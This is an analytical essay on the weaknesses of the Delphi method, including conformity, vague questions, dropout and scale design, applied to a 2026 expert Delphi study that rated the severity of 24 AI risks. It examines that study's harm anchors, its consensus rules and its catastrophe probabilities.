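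Sackman believed that Delphi panels converge mainly because of suggestion, and compared them with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a completely dark room with one fixed point of light, which seems to drift in such conditions. People on their own gave widely different estimates of how far it moved. When they sat in groups of two or three and heard each other's estimates, their answers soon settled around a common value. Sackman pointed out that Sherif's groups took about as many rounds to converge as Delphi panels usually do.

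Defining harm is more exposed to this effect than estimating a quantity. Sherif's subjects had nothing to go on except each other. An engineer who estimates how long an attack would keep a hospital offline can think of real cases, but a panellist who has to decide whether a harm belongs on level three or level four of an unfamiliar scale is much closer to the position of Sherif's subjects.

Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021), in *‘More of an art than a science’?*, note that the panellists who start furthest from the average tend to move the most. This looks like conformity, but those panellists could instead be correcting mistakes. Extreme answers are more likely than others to be slips or misreadings, and people would correct some of those if they were simply asked again. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a control group that answers twice without feedback. In the earlier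 RAND experiments, students who did this became no more accurate, so feedback seems to help in at least some settings.

Reviewers have disagreed about how Delphi produces its results. Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) found no evidence that panels reach consensus by spreading information among their members. He concluded that consensus comes mainly from the pressure to conform that members feel when they see the statistical summary. He also found no evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, though Rowe and Wright's tallies eight years later supported a less harsh verdict. Drumm and colleagues cite Rowe's more favourable explanation that Delphi works because people receive feedback and get a chance to reconsider, particularly if the feedback includes reasons or other information as well as statistics.

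Part of this disagreement may come from the kind of study researchers have been able to run. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), laboratory versions of Delphi often ask panellists for a single number without having them justify extreme estimates in writing. A panellist who sees only a median has no argument to assess, and can only ignore the number or move toward it. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate conformity in full Delphi studies, where panellists explain their answers.

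The usual remedy for conformity is to give panellists each other's reasons as well as the numbers. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed, because Dalkey's students were no more accurate after reading each other's reasons. Reasons still help an outsider check why ratings changed. If a panellist raises her rating and writes that she hadn't considered the cost of investigating a break-in, we know why she moved, which we wouldn't if she had seen only a median. A facilitator with a large online panel could learn more by randomly assigning members to see only the numbers, only the reasons or both, then comparing how far each group moves.

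Anonymity is also supposed to reduce pressure, but OBrien doubted that it does. He counted 19 studies that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones. Thirteen found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six found differences of little practical importance. But the anonymous questionnaires in these studies hid respondents' identities from the researcher, whereas Delphi mainly hides panellists from each other. A junior employee of an AI company may tell a researcher something she would not say in front of her employer's chief scientist.

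### Did the panellists answer the question that the facilitator meant?

Sackman thought most Delphi questions were so vague that panellists were reading their own ideas into them, as patients do with inkblots. One of his examples came from a 1971 study by Baran, which he considered among the best available. The study covered future information services in the home, including one for "cashless-society transactions". In the first round, estimates of the average transaction ranged from one cent to $100. Estimates of how much of the market the service would reach within five years of mass introduction ranged from 5% to 90%.

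The panellists were probably imagining different services. One might have been thinking of a fee for reading one newspaper page and another of the weekly groceries, and both could be right about what they had in mind. Feedback would have drawn their numbers together without either of them learning what the other meant. A second panel might even have reached a similar median, and the result would have looked reliable although nobody could say what it referred to.

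Panellists may also answer too quickly to notice an ambiguity. Sackman timed himself on a Bell Canada questionnaire with 207 items, which the instructions said should take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per item. He was only one person, but anyone who kept to the hour would have had to work slightly faster. Nineteen seconds may be enough to decide whether a death is worse than an outage, but it is not enough to decide whether an AI system that denies people loans on biased grounds does more harm than one that leaks their medical records.

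To remedy this, the facilitator can ask fewer questions, attach a short concrete case to each one, and have a few people explain each question in their own words before the panel sees it. Thompson, who experimented with Delphi on drug abuse in the early 1970s, found that the field had no agreed vocabulary and that writing questions everyone would read the same way would take substantial testing. The field of AI harm seems to have much the same problem.

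The choice of response scale may matter less than the wording. Drumm and colleagues cite a Delphi study in which patients rated treatment goals on scales of three, five or nine points, and the three scales were equally reliable. Changing the scale partway through a study is riskier. Drumm and colleagues also list a study of pharmacists' roles in disasters, in which Watson and colleagues gave 15 panellists a five-point scale in round one, then removed the neutral midpoint for the later rounds. Consensus required 80% to agree or strongly agree.

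Suppose that in round one, ten of the 15 panellists agreed with an item, three were neutral and two disagreed, so agreement was 67%. With the midpoint gone, the three neutral panellists have to choose a side. If two of them choose "agree", the item passes with exactly 80%, even if none of them has become more convinced. The change could also work against an item, since Drumm and colleagues note evidence that forcing a choice can push undecided people toward a negative answer. Because of these possible effects, readers can't compare the rounds properly.

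### How dropout can produce a consensus

OBrien mentions one Delphi study that lost about 80% of its panel and two with return rates of around 30%. The number who leave matters much less than whether people with one view leave more often than people with another.

In an invented study, 40 panellists say whether they agree with a definition of harm, and consensus requires 75% agreement. Twelve leave after the first round, and nobody changes their mind.

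| | Started | Left | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| Disagree | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Share who agree | 60% | 17% | 79% |

Agreement rises from 60% (24 of 40 panelists) to 79% (22 of 28), and the facilitator can announce a consensus. Agreement rose because 92% of the supporters stayed but only 38% of the opponents did. The odds of agreement grow by the ratio of those two rates, from 1.5 (24 to 16) to about 3.7 (22 to 6). If half of each group had left, the study would have lost more people, but agreement would have stayed at 60%.

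Limited evidence supports Turoff's warning that dissenters tend to leave. Sackman could find only one study that had looked at dropouts, Bedford's on home communications. The people who left had answered fewer of the questions and had been considerably more critical of the study and of how useful its questions were. Some thought it neglected social and psychological considerations. People who criticize a questionnaire don't always disagree with its statements, but when a definition is disputed, the critics and the dissenters probably overlap.

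First-round answers can show how much of a rise in agreement came from dropout. In the example, 79% of the people who finished had already agreed in the first round, so the whole increase came from people leaving. The facilitator can also count everyone who left as still holding their first view, which gives 60% here, and publish both figures. If the statement passes either way, dropout probably didn't decide the result.

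Preventing dropout is harder. Turoff and Martino recommended paying panellists, but Sackman reports no test of whether it works. The evidence on shorter questionnaires is mixed. OBrien cites one study in which panellists complained about length and another in which longer questionnaires had higher return rates, perhaps because they went to more committed people. Facilitators should at least ask people why they leave, since "I was too busy" and "your question assumes the answer" have very different implications for the result.

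### Sackman's critique and the replies

Sackman had already made most of these complaints in a 1974 assessment published by RAND, which had invented the method. He judged about 150 Delphi studies by the standards that the American Psychological Association and two other professional bodies had set for psychological tests, and found that they failed on nearly every point he considered. Those standards required, for instance, that a test's publisher state its margin of error, describe the people it had been tried on, and warn users if nobody had checked its long-term predictions.

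He also argued that nobody has to answer for a Delphi panel's advice if it turns out to be bad. The panellists are anonymous, the facilitator only reports what they said, and the official who uses the result can claim to have followed the best advice available.

Olaf Helmer defended Delphi, calling Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to responses in 1975. According to OBrien, Helmer rejected all of Sackman's criticisms but accepted that many others were justified, and he listed questions that needed more research. Twiss thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but were hard to dismiss entirely because RAND had chosen to publish them.

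Twiss had a point. Sackman himself wrote that he had suggested, "but not proven", that most Delphi results were unreliable. Failing to report a margin of error is bad practice, but it doesn't show that the error was large. But Delphi's defenders were asking governments and companies to rely on it, so it was up to them to produce the evidence. Three years after the replies, OBrien's review still concluded that the method was unproven.

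Many of Sackman's criticisms are about poor practice. Vague questions, rushed answers, missing margins of error and unexplained dropout would spoil any survey, and a careful facilitator can avoid them or at least report them. Sackman recommended replacing Delphi with a better-designed questionnaire, but running Delphi better could also fix these faults.

Once panellists have seen the group's answers, their own are no longer independent, so the usual statistical tests, which assume independence, can't be applied straightforwardly to later rounds. Whoever writes the summary also always has some influence on the panel's conclusions. Anonymity lets panellists speak freely but makes them harder to hold to account. Facilitators can reduce this problem by publishing panellists' names and interests without revealing who gave which answer. Doing so would have exposed the asbestos panellists' interests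 at once.

Sackman complained that nobody repeated Delphi studies. Nothing in the method prevents replication, but it is expensive, and a facilitator who already has a consensus has little reason to risk losing it. Shekelle's design allows replication within a single study. A facilitator who has recruited 60 experts can randomly divide them into three panels of 20 and keep the panels apart until the end. Each panel's median will be less precise than that of a single panel of 60, but readers can see whether all three panels drew the line between serious and catastrophic harm in the same place.

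## How did the largest Delphi study of AI risk define harm?

The largest Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), defined harm using a five-level severity scale that the researchers set before the first round. They gave 272 experts a list of 24 risks and asked how likely each risk was to cause harm at each level. The experts did not vote on the scale itself, so the study does not show where they would draw the line between severe and catastrophic harm.

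Saeri and colleagues had good reason to supply a definition, because without a common scale each expert would have decided for themselves what "catastrophic" meant. They used the best scale they could find and acknowledge most of its faults, but some of those faults are large enough to change what a rating means.

### What the panellists had to do

Panellists rated severity only for the risks they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points across the five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. An expert with no idea could put 20 points on every level, whereas a single rating of 3 would have hidden that uncertainty.

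They did this for two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, without extra measures aimed at AI. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

One risk can cause several kinds of harm. In such cases, the rule was to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to the study's online dashboard by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. For example, AI-enabled fraud that cost $50 million (level 3) and exposed the records of two million people (level 4) would count as level 4.

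### Twenty-four risks in seven domains

The list of risks comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Peter Slattery, a member of the study's core team, built the repository with colleagues by sorting 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

| Domain | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Loss of privacy |
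| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Dangerous capabilities |

The list mixes hazards, harms and causes. "Dangerous capabilities" is a hazard, since an AI system may be able to design a weapon without anyone ever building it. "Environmental harm" is a harm, and "competitive dynamics" is a cause, since companies or countries racing to deploy AI make other risks worse. Some panellists noticed this, and one wrote that a lack of transparency has no meaningful effect on society in itself and that its consequences belong under other risks.

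Saeri and colleagues chose the list partly because its categories were meant to cover everything without overlapping, but they concede that some do overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

The same kind of death can also count under several risks. When rating competitive dynamics, one panellist cited a teenager's suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, arguing that competition leads companies to build chatbots that keep people engaged. Another panellist cited suicides linked to dependence on AI under "loss of human agency and autonomy". Both placements are reasonable, but adding up the expected harm from the 24 risks would count some deaths twice.

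The wording of some categories may also have raised their ratings. The descriptions of dangerous capabilities and of weapons and cyberattacks both mention "mass harm", while the description of unequal performance mentions "reduced benefits" and "increased effort". A panellist who has read about mass harm is less likely to put many points on "minor". The two weapons-related risks may well deserve higher ratings, but the wording makes it harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the panellists' own judgment.

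### Five levels, ten areas of harm

The severity scale describes each level in ten areas of harm. The table shortens the anchors for four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
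| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Data on more than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

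The other six areas are damage to infrastructure, damage to property, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, and human and civil rights.

The study sets a much higher bar for "catastrophic" than California's law, whose thresholds of more than fifty people and more than a billion dollars fall at levels 3 and 4 of the study's scale. The levels also vary a lot in width. The top of level 4 is 100 times the bottom for financial loss and 10,000 times the bottom for physical harm, so an accident that killed 150 people and a pandemic that killed 900,000 would both be rated level 4.

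### A scale for incidents

The ten areas of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) spent a year classifying about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI systems that went wrong. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, they then set out a framework for recording harm from AI so that people who keep such records could compare and combine them.

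The framework divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can check whether it happened, as with a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm, such as a loss of privacy, usually can't be observed directly. Five of the ten areas of harm are tangible (physical harm, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment) and five are intangible.

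Hoffmann and Frase found that people disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's AI-controlled camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

The researchers included the five intangible areas because those were the ones they had found in the incident reports. They wrote that the list was not complete and named psychological and reputational harm as possible additions. They left severity levels to future work.

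The levels came from Simon Mylius, one of the Delphi study's many co-authors. His *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the incidents in the database on a severity scale covering the ten CSET areas. He warned that he did "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". A level 4 privacy harm was worse than a level 3 privacy harm, but he made no claim about how it compared with a level 4 physical harm.

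The scale was not straightforward to apply, even to past events. In spot checks, Mylius found that the tool's ratings might differ from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents, more often in areas where the scale used verbal descriptions than in those where it used numbers.

Mylius had used the scale to rate single past incidents, separately for each area of harm. Saeri and colleagues then asked the Delphi panel to use it to forecast the harm from a whole category of risk over five years, combining ten areas of harm into one rating.

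The lower levels of the scale are almost useless for rating a whole category of risk. One death or a loss of $1 million is serious for a single incident, but across the whole world over five years it is close to certain for many of these risks, so the five-level scale effectively has three levels for them. Several panellists therefore gave little or no weight to the bottom levels. One pointed out that lawyers had already filed court documents citing cases that an AI system had made up, and that a single such mistake could easily cost $10,000, the bottom of level 2.

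The study's question also leaves unclear whether panellists should add harms together. If AI-enabled fraud cost $25 billion a year and the largest single scam took $40 million, the five-year total of $125 billion would be catastrophic, but the worst single event would be only substantial. Some panellists evidently added up the losses, because they wrote of a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five. Others may have pictured one disastrous event.

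This matters most for slow, widespread harm. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which now hosts the incident scale, the scale rates individual incidents and so does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as worker displacement. Yet "inequality and unemployment" was one of the 24 risks the panel had to rate. The tracker has also added three areas of harm to the original ten: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The Delphi panel had no separate column for any of these, although the description of overreliance mentions emotional dependence.

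### A $50 billion loss fits no level

Before the study began, Saeri and colleagues asked six experts from research, policy and industry to complete the survey while thinking aloud. The draft scale counted a financial loss of more than $10 billion as catastrophic. The experts thought this threshold was too low compared with the rest of the scale, and estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime already exceeded it. Research on global catastrophes also tends to use a threshold of $100 billion or more, so Saeri and colleagues raised theirs to $100 billion.

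Saeri and colleagues left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion is too large to count as severe and too small to count as catastrophic. The scale for property damage has the same gap. They explain that a sixth level would have given panellists more to think about without making the ratings much more precise. But they could have closed the gap without a new level by extending level 4 to $100 billion. The financial band would then have been wider, but still much narrower than the band for deaths.

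At least one panellist asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. By then, changing the levels would probably have made the rounds hard to compare.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A panellist spreads her 100 points for one risk like this:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion loss counted as catastrophic | 5 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 15 | 3.35 |
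| $50 billion loss counted as severe | 5 | 15 | 35 | 38 | 7 | 3.27 |

In both rows, she thinks there is an 8% chance that the worst harm will be a loss of about $50 billion. Only her choice of level differs. To get the mean, we multiply each level by its probability and add up the results:

(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.35) + (4 × 0.30) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.35

Moving 8 percentage points down one level lowers the mean by only 0.08, but it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 7%, even though she expects the same events. If half of a panel made each choice, the average chance of catastrophe would be 11%, a figure none of them gave.

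Saeri and colleagues use a 10% chance of catastrophe as a reference level when comparing risks, and they acknowledge that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across it. How often this happened is unclear, because it depends on how many panellists were thinking of losses in the gap. The mean is less sensitive to the gap, but very different distributions can have the same mean. A panellist who put 65 points on level 3 and 35 on level 4 would also have a mean of 3.35, with no chance of catastrophe.

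### Are a million deaths as bad as the end of democracy?

Rating a risk by its highest level in any area works only if a given level is about equally bad in every area. Otherwise, a risk that just reaches level 5 for privacy will outrank one that almost reaches level 5 for deaths, even if the deaths are far worse. Mylius had explicitly declined to claim that levels on his scale were equivalent across areas.

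Saeri and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, in which people could not remove an authoritarian government, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Someone else could reasonably think it less bad than a million deaths, since people living under a dictatorship are still alive. This disagreement is about values, so more evidence about AI would not settle it.

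The lower levels raise similar doubts. Election interference is "minor", the same level as a financial loss of as little as $10,000. An authoritarian takeover is "severe", as is a loss of $100 million, which a large company might survive without much trouble. Few people would accept either comparison.

Even the harm areas with numeric thresholds are inconsistent with each other. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 casualties or $100 million, so both equate one casualty with $1 million. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is only $100,000 per death, so financial losses reach the top level much more easily than deaths do. The pilot made the scale more consistent by raising level 5's financial threshold from $10 billion, but the threshold would have to be $1 trillion to match the lower levels.

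Saeri and colleagues suspect that some panellists concentrated on financial harm because it was easy to quantify. One panellist calculated that the harm would count as catastrophic if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, which comes to $100 billion in lost wages. The same panellist pointed out that this could happen while society as a whole was flourishing.

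### No column for AI systems

One of the 24 risks, "AI welfare and rights", concerns how people treat AI systems that might be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as suffering. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues told panellists to use the column for human and civil rights and adapt it where appropriate.

Panellists found this risk difficult to rate, and their comments show they were rating different things. One thought there was a more than 99.999% chance that it would amount to nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might be far worse than all factory farming to date. Another thought today's systems very probably had no welfare to protect, and rated the harm that people might do to society by wrongly believing otherwise. The first was judging harm to AI systems and the second harm to people, so an average of their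 answers wouldn't measure either kind of harm.

Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare ratings out of their main figures and published them in the supplementary materials. They warn readers not to take the low ratings to mean that the risk is unimportant. This was a sensible way to handle a failed question. The scale has no column for animals, so the study probably undercounts harm to them too.

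Adding a column would have forced the researchers to take a position on who can be harmed. If the column described the suffering of AI systems, panellists could put all their points on "negligible" either because they think such suffering impossible or because they think AI systems may become sentient but expect people to treat them well. The ratings would be the same for both views. It would help to ask separately how likely AI systems are to be capable of suffering by 2030 and how badly people would treat them if they were.

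### Harm compared with what?

One panellist asked whether harm meant "some notion of absolute harm" or the difference between the world with AI and the world without it. The study's materials are unclear on this. People continue to use AI in both scenarios, so neither provides a comparison with a world without it.

The panellist gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, making them look healthier than they are. Those patients are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. The alternative might be an expensive blood test, which their insurance might not cover. The panellist asked whether the deaths should count in full, or only relative to what would have happened under that alternative.

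The answer changes the level. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 60 patients a year, or 300 over five years, die because the formula overestimated their kidney function.

| Baseline | Deaths that count over five years | Level for physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly accurate formula | 300 | Severe |
| The blood test, where 50 patients a year would die because they could not get it | 50 | Substantial |
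| The blood test, where 70 patients a year would die because they could not get it | None, since the formula prevents 50 deaths | Negligible |

All three rows describe the same formula and the same 300 deaths. But donated kidneys are scarce, so if one patient misses out, another may get the transplant and live. The total number of deaths might then barely change, and the harm would lie mainly in which group bears them. That harm belongs under differential treatment on the scale.

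In the CSET framework, Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as an AI harm if it would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently. In the second row of the table, only ten deaths a year would have been avoided without the formula, but all 60 would have been avoided with a better one. Because the test allows both comparisons, it works for deciding whether a case belongs in a database, but not for deciding how much harm the system did.

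Panellists seem to have used different baselines. One, rating dangerous capabilities, estimated the *additional* casualties that AI-enhanced drones had caused in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another, rating the loss of a shared sense of reality, cited the harm from the entire war, along with trade wars and deaths from disagreements during the Covid pandemic, without separating out AI's share. The second approach will nearly always give a higher rating, so some of the disagreement between panellists may come from their choice of baseline rather than their views about AI.

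The best baseline depends on the purpose. A court deciding whether to compensate a patient's family would want to know whether a better formula would have saved that patient. A health ministry deciding whether to ban the formula would need to know what doctors would use instead. For a forecast of global risk, the most likely alternative is probably the best baseline, though panellists would have to guess what that is. A facilitator should at least choose one baseline and state it in the question.

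### A Delphi study of the anchors

Saeri and colleagues write that making the levels equivalent would not be easy without a dedicated Delphi study. They list such a study, to seek consensus on the harm anchors, as a possible extension of their work. Six people tested the scale before 272 experts used it, so there is a good case for giving it more attention.

Before asking for ratings, the facilitator of that study would have to settle whether the scale covers single events or totals over a period, what the baseline is, and who or what can be harmed. Otherwise, panellists could disagree about whether $100 billion is catastrophic only because some were thinking of one year and others of five. Closing the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion does not require a panel.

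The panel would be most useful for comparing different kinds of harm. The facilitator could give panellists pairs of concrete cases and ask which is worse, instead of asking whether they agree with a finished table. One pair might be a cyberattack that kills 300 people in hospitals and a leak of 50 million people's medical records. If nearly everyone thought the attack was worse, the table should no longer put the two cases at the same level.

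Panellists would probably never agree on how some pairs of harms compare. The panel on moral injury could not agree on how severe an event had to be, even though it was considering only one condition. If the panel stays divided, or if separate panels reach different answers, the facilitator could drop the rule about the highest level and have panellists rate each area of harm separately, as Mylius did with incidents. This would take panellists much longer, but they would not have to decide how many deaths are as bad as the end of democracy.

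## What did the 272 experts in that study agree on, and how far can the figures be trusted?

The 272 experts mostly agreed about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them, but Saeri and colleagues report that they differed sharply on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The study's best-known result is an average of these differing estimates. It gives 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes extra measures.

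### Who the experts were

To recruit panellists, Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, and asked panellists to nominate colleagues. They also put a self-nomination form online and approached people through their professional networks. They could calculate a response rate only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists (40% of the total) presumably came through the online form or the networks, and it is unknown how many people saw those invitations and ignored them.

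To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues checked this with screening questions at the start of the survey. Of the 272 experts, 269 met the job requirement and 228 met both.

Of the 227 panellists who named their type of employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments, so the groups it held most responsible had little say in the result. Splitting the results by employer would show whether the 21 panellists from government and frontier AI companies disagreed.

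The paper has 188 authors, many of them apparently panellists. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that two Commonwealth Bank of Australia employees joined the panel, and two of the bank's employees are among the authors. Other authors work for companies such as Credo AI and Trustible, which sell software for managing AI risks and would benefit if more customers worried about those risks. These interests probably had little effect on the averages, since two bank employees can't shift the mean of 80 answers far. The long author list may matter more after publication, because many of the people best placed to criticise the study helped to write it.

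Of the 211 people who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America, an imbalance that Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. One panellist argued that the global south is especially vulnerable if AI resources concentrate in the north, and a more balanced panel might have given that view more weight. Saeri and colleagues suggest reweighting future samples, but reweighting this one would mean relying on two people to represent all of Africa.

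Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, roughly eight each on average. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This kept experts from guessing about risks outside their knowledge, but it also meant that each risk had a different group of raters, so comparing two risks also means comparing two groups of people. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may be unusually concerned about their own areas, and people often choose a field because it worries them.

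### Three rounds and an AI-written summary

The panel answered online questionnaires in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's answers and an AI-generated summary of the written comments, followed by the comments themselves. For example, according to the summary on the risk that AI pursues goals of its own, most commenters doubted that pragmatic measures would be enough. Twelve comments appeared below it.

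Panellists did read these summaries. One quoted the summary on AI goals to argue against a view it described, that AI systems have no goals because they only reflect human values. Using a language model was sensible with so many comments to condense, and anyone who distrusted the summary could check it against the originals. But busy people will often have read only the summary, so its emphasis may have influenced the ratings. Saeri and colleagues could have tested this by giving half the panel a summary written by a person.

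In later rounds, the questionnaire was pre-filled with each panellist's previous answers. This saved time and reminded panellists what they had said, but it also made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. An unchanged rating is therefore weak evidence that the panellist reconsidered it and still agreed.

Some panellists changed their minds. One raised a rating for the education sector from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" after reading other people's comments, while another wrote "I stand by my prior estimates". It is unclear how common either response was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* describes public charts that compare the risks with one another and the two scenarios with each other, but it mentions no comparison between rounds. Without the first-round and final ratings side by side, readers can't tell whether the three rounds achieved anything that a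 single questionnaire would not have.

Panellists may also have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings in response to feedback. The supplement labels its sample of vulnerability feedback "Rounds 2 and 3" but its sample of severity feedback only "Round 3".

Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is good retention for a Delphi study. However, the published range of 34 to 163 raters per risk matches the number who claimed expertise among all 272, including the 58 who did not finish. Either the team kept the earlier answers of people who left, or some of the final averages are based on fewer people than the range suggests.

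### Where the panel agreed

Panellists rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each is to a risk and how responsible it is for addressing that risk. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but affected stakeholders had median responsibility ratings of only 2 or 3. General-purpose AI developers and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Companies that provide computing power and data were rated the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

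Panellists also rated 14 sectors of the economy, and judged information, national security and finance to be the most vulnerable. They agreed almost unanimously that the sector covering accommodation and food is not very vulnerable. Those who gave it a low rating may have been thinking of hotels, but the sector also includes civic and religious organisations. One panellist pointed out that a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

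The definitions created a similar problem. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. A regulator may have a strong obligation to deal with AI-enabled fraud without having done anything to cause it, so a panellist could reasonably rate its responsibility as 2 or 5. One panellist rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. Vulnerability combined exposure with sensitivity, and another panellist objected that attacks on AI systems harm users even though developers and deployers are the ones exposed to them.

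Saeri and colleagues consider most disagreement about vulnerability to be empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve it, and most disagreement about responsibility to be normative. The panellists' comments support this. One compared developers to makers of solar panels, who owe nothing to coal miners who lose their jobs. Another thought developers primarily responsible for the loss of human autonomy because everything else depends on how they design their systems. Counting lost jobs would not settle which of them is right. High agreement that developers are responsible shows that most of this panel thinks so, but it does not show that developers should be responsible.

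### Three versions of the consensus rule

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule to ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, but they describe it differently in different places. In the main text, at least 90% of ratings must be within one point of the median and more than 60% must be exactly on it. In the supplement, the second figure is more than 50%. The captions of the charts that mark consensus give only the 90% condition. An item with 55% of its ratings on the median, like the invented statement about unauthorised access after its third round, would meet the supplement's threshold but not the main text's. The published charts do not show which version the team used.

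The choice of version also affects the study's finding that experts agreed most at the extremes. Among combinations of an actor and a risk, 81% of those with a median vulnerability of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Because 5 is the highest rating, a median of 5 means that more than half of the ratings are 5. The 50% condition is then always met, so an item passes whenever at least 90% of panellists choose 4 or 5. With a median of 3, the 50% condition can fail. If 30% of panellists choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, everyone is within one point of the median, but the item fails because only 40% chose the median itself.

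Part of the stronger agreement at the extremes may therefore come from the rule rather than the experts. But the 90% condition is harder to meet at the extremes, since a median of 5 allows only two ratings while a median of 3 allows three. To separate these effects, Saeri and colleagues would need to publish how many items pass under each version.

### Eighteen risks above 10%

For each risk, Saeri and colleagues averaged the probability that panellists gave to "catastrophic" harm, the level of the severity scale that starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm of another kind. The table shows five of the risks with high averages.

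| Risk | Panellists who claimed to know it | Business as Usual | Pragmatic Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | 17% | 9% |

The study's own top five differs slightly because it ranks risks by mean severity across all five levels. False information is fifth and misalignment drops out, although panellists gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe (17%, against 13% for false information).

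Saeri and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the panel's answers and averaging each one. The intervals run from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. They overlap so much that the order of the risks is uncertain. The three mean severities are also nearly equal, at 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so the count of "18 of 24" is uncertain too.

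The intervals account only for random variation in which experts took part. If the whole panel overestimated a risk, recruiting more people like them would narrow the interval around the same overestimate.

Under Pragmatic Mitigations, five risks stay above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). This count is also fragile, because environmental harm had the fewest raters of any risk, and inequality and unemployment is only two percentage points above misalignment (9%).

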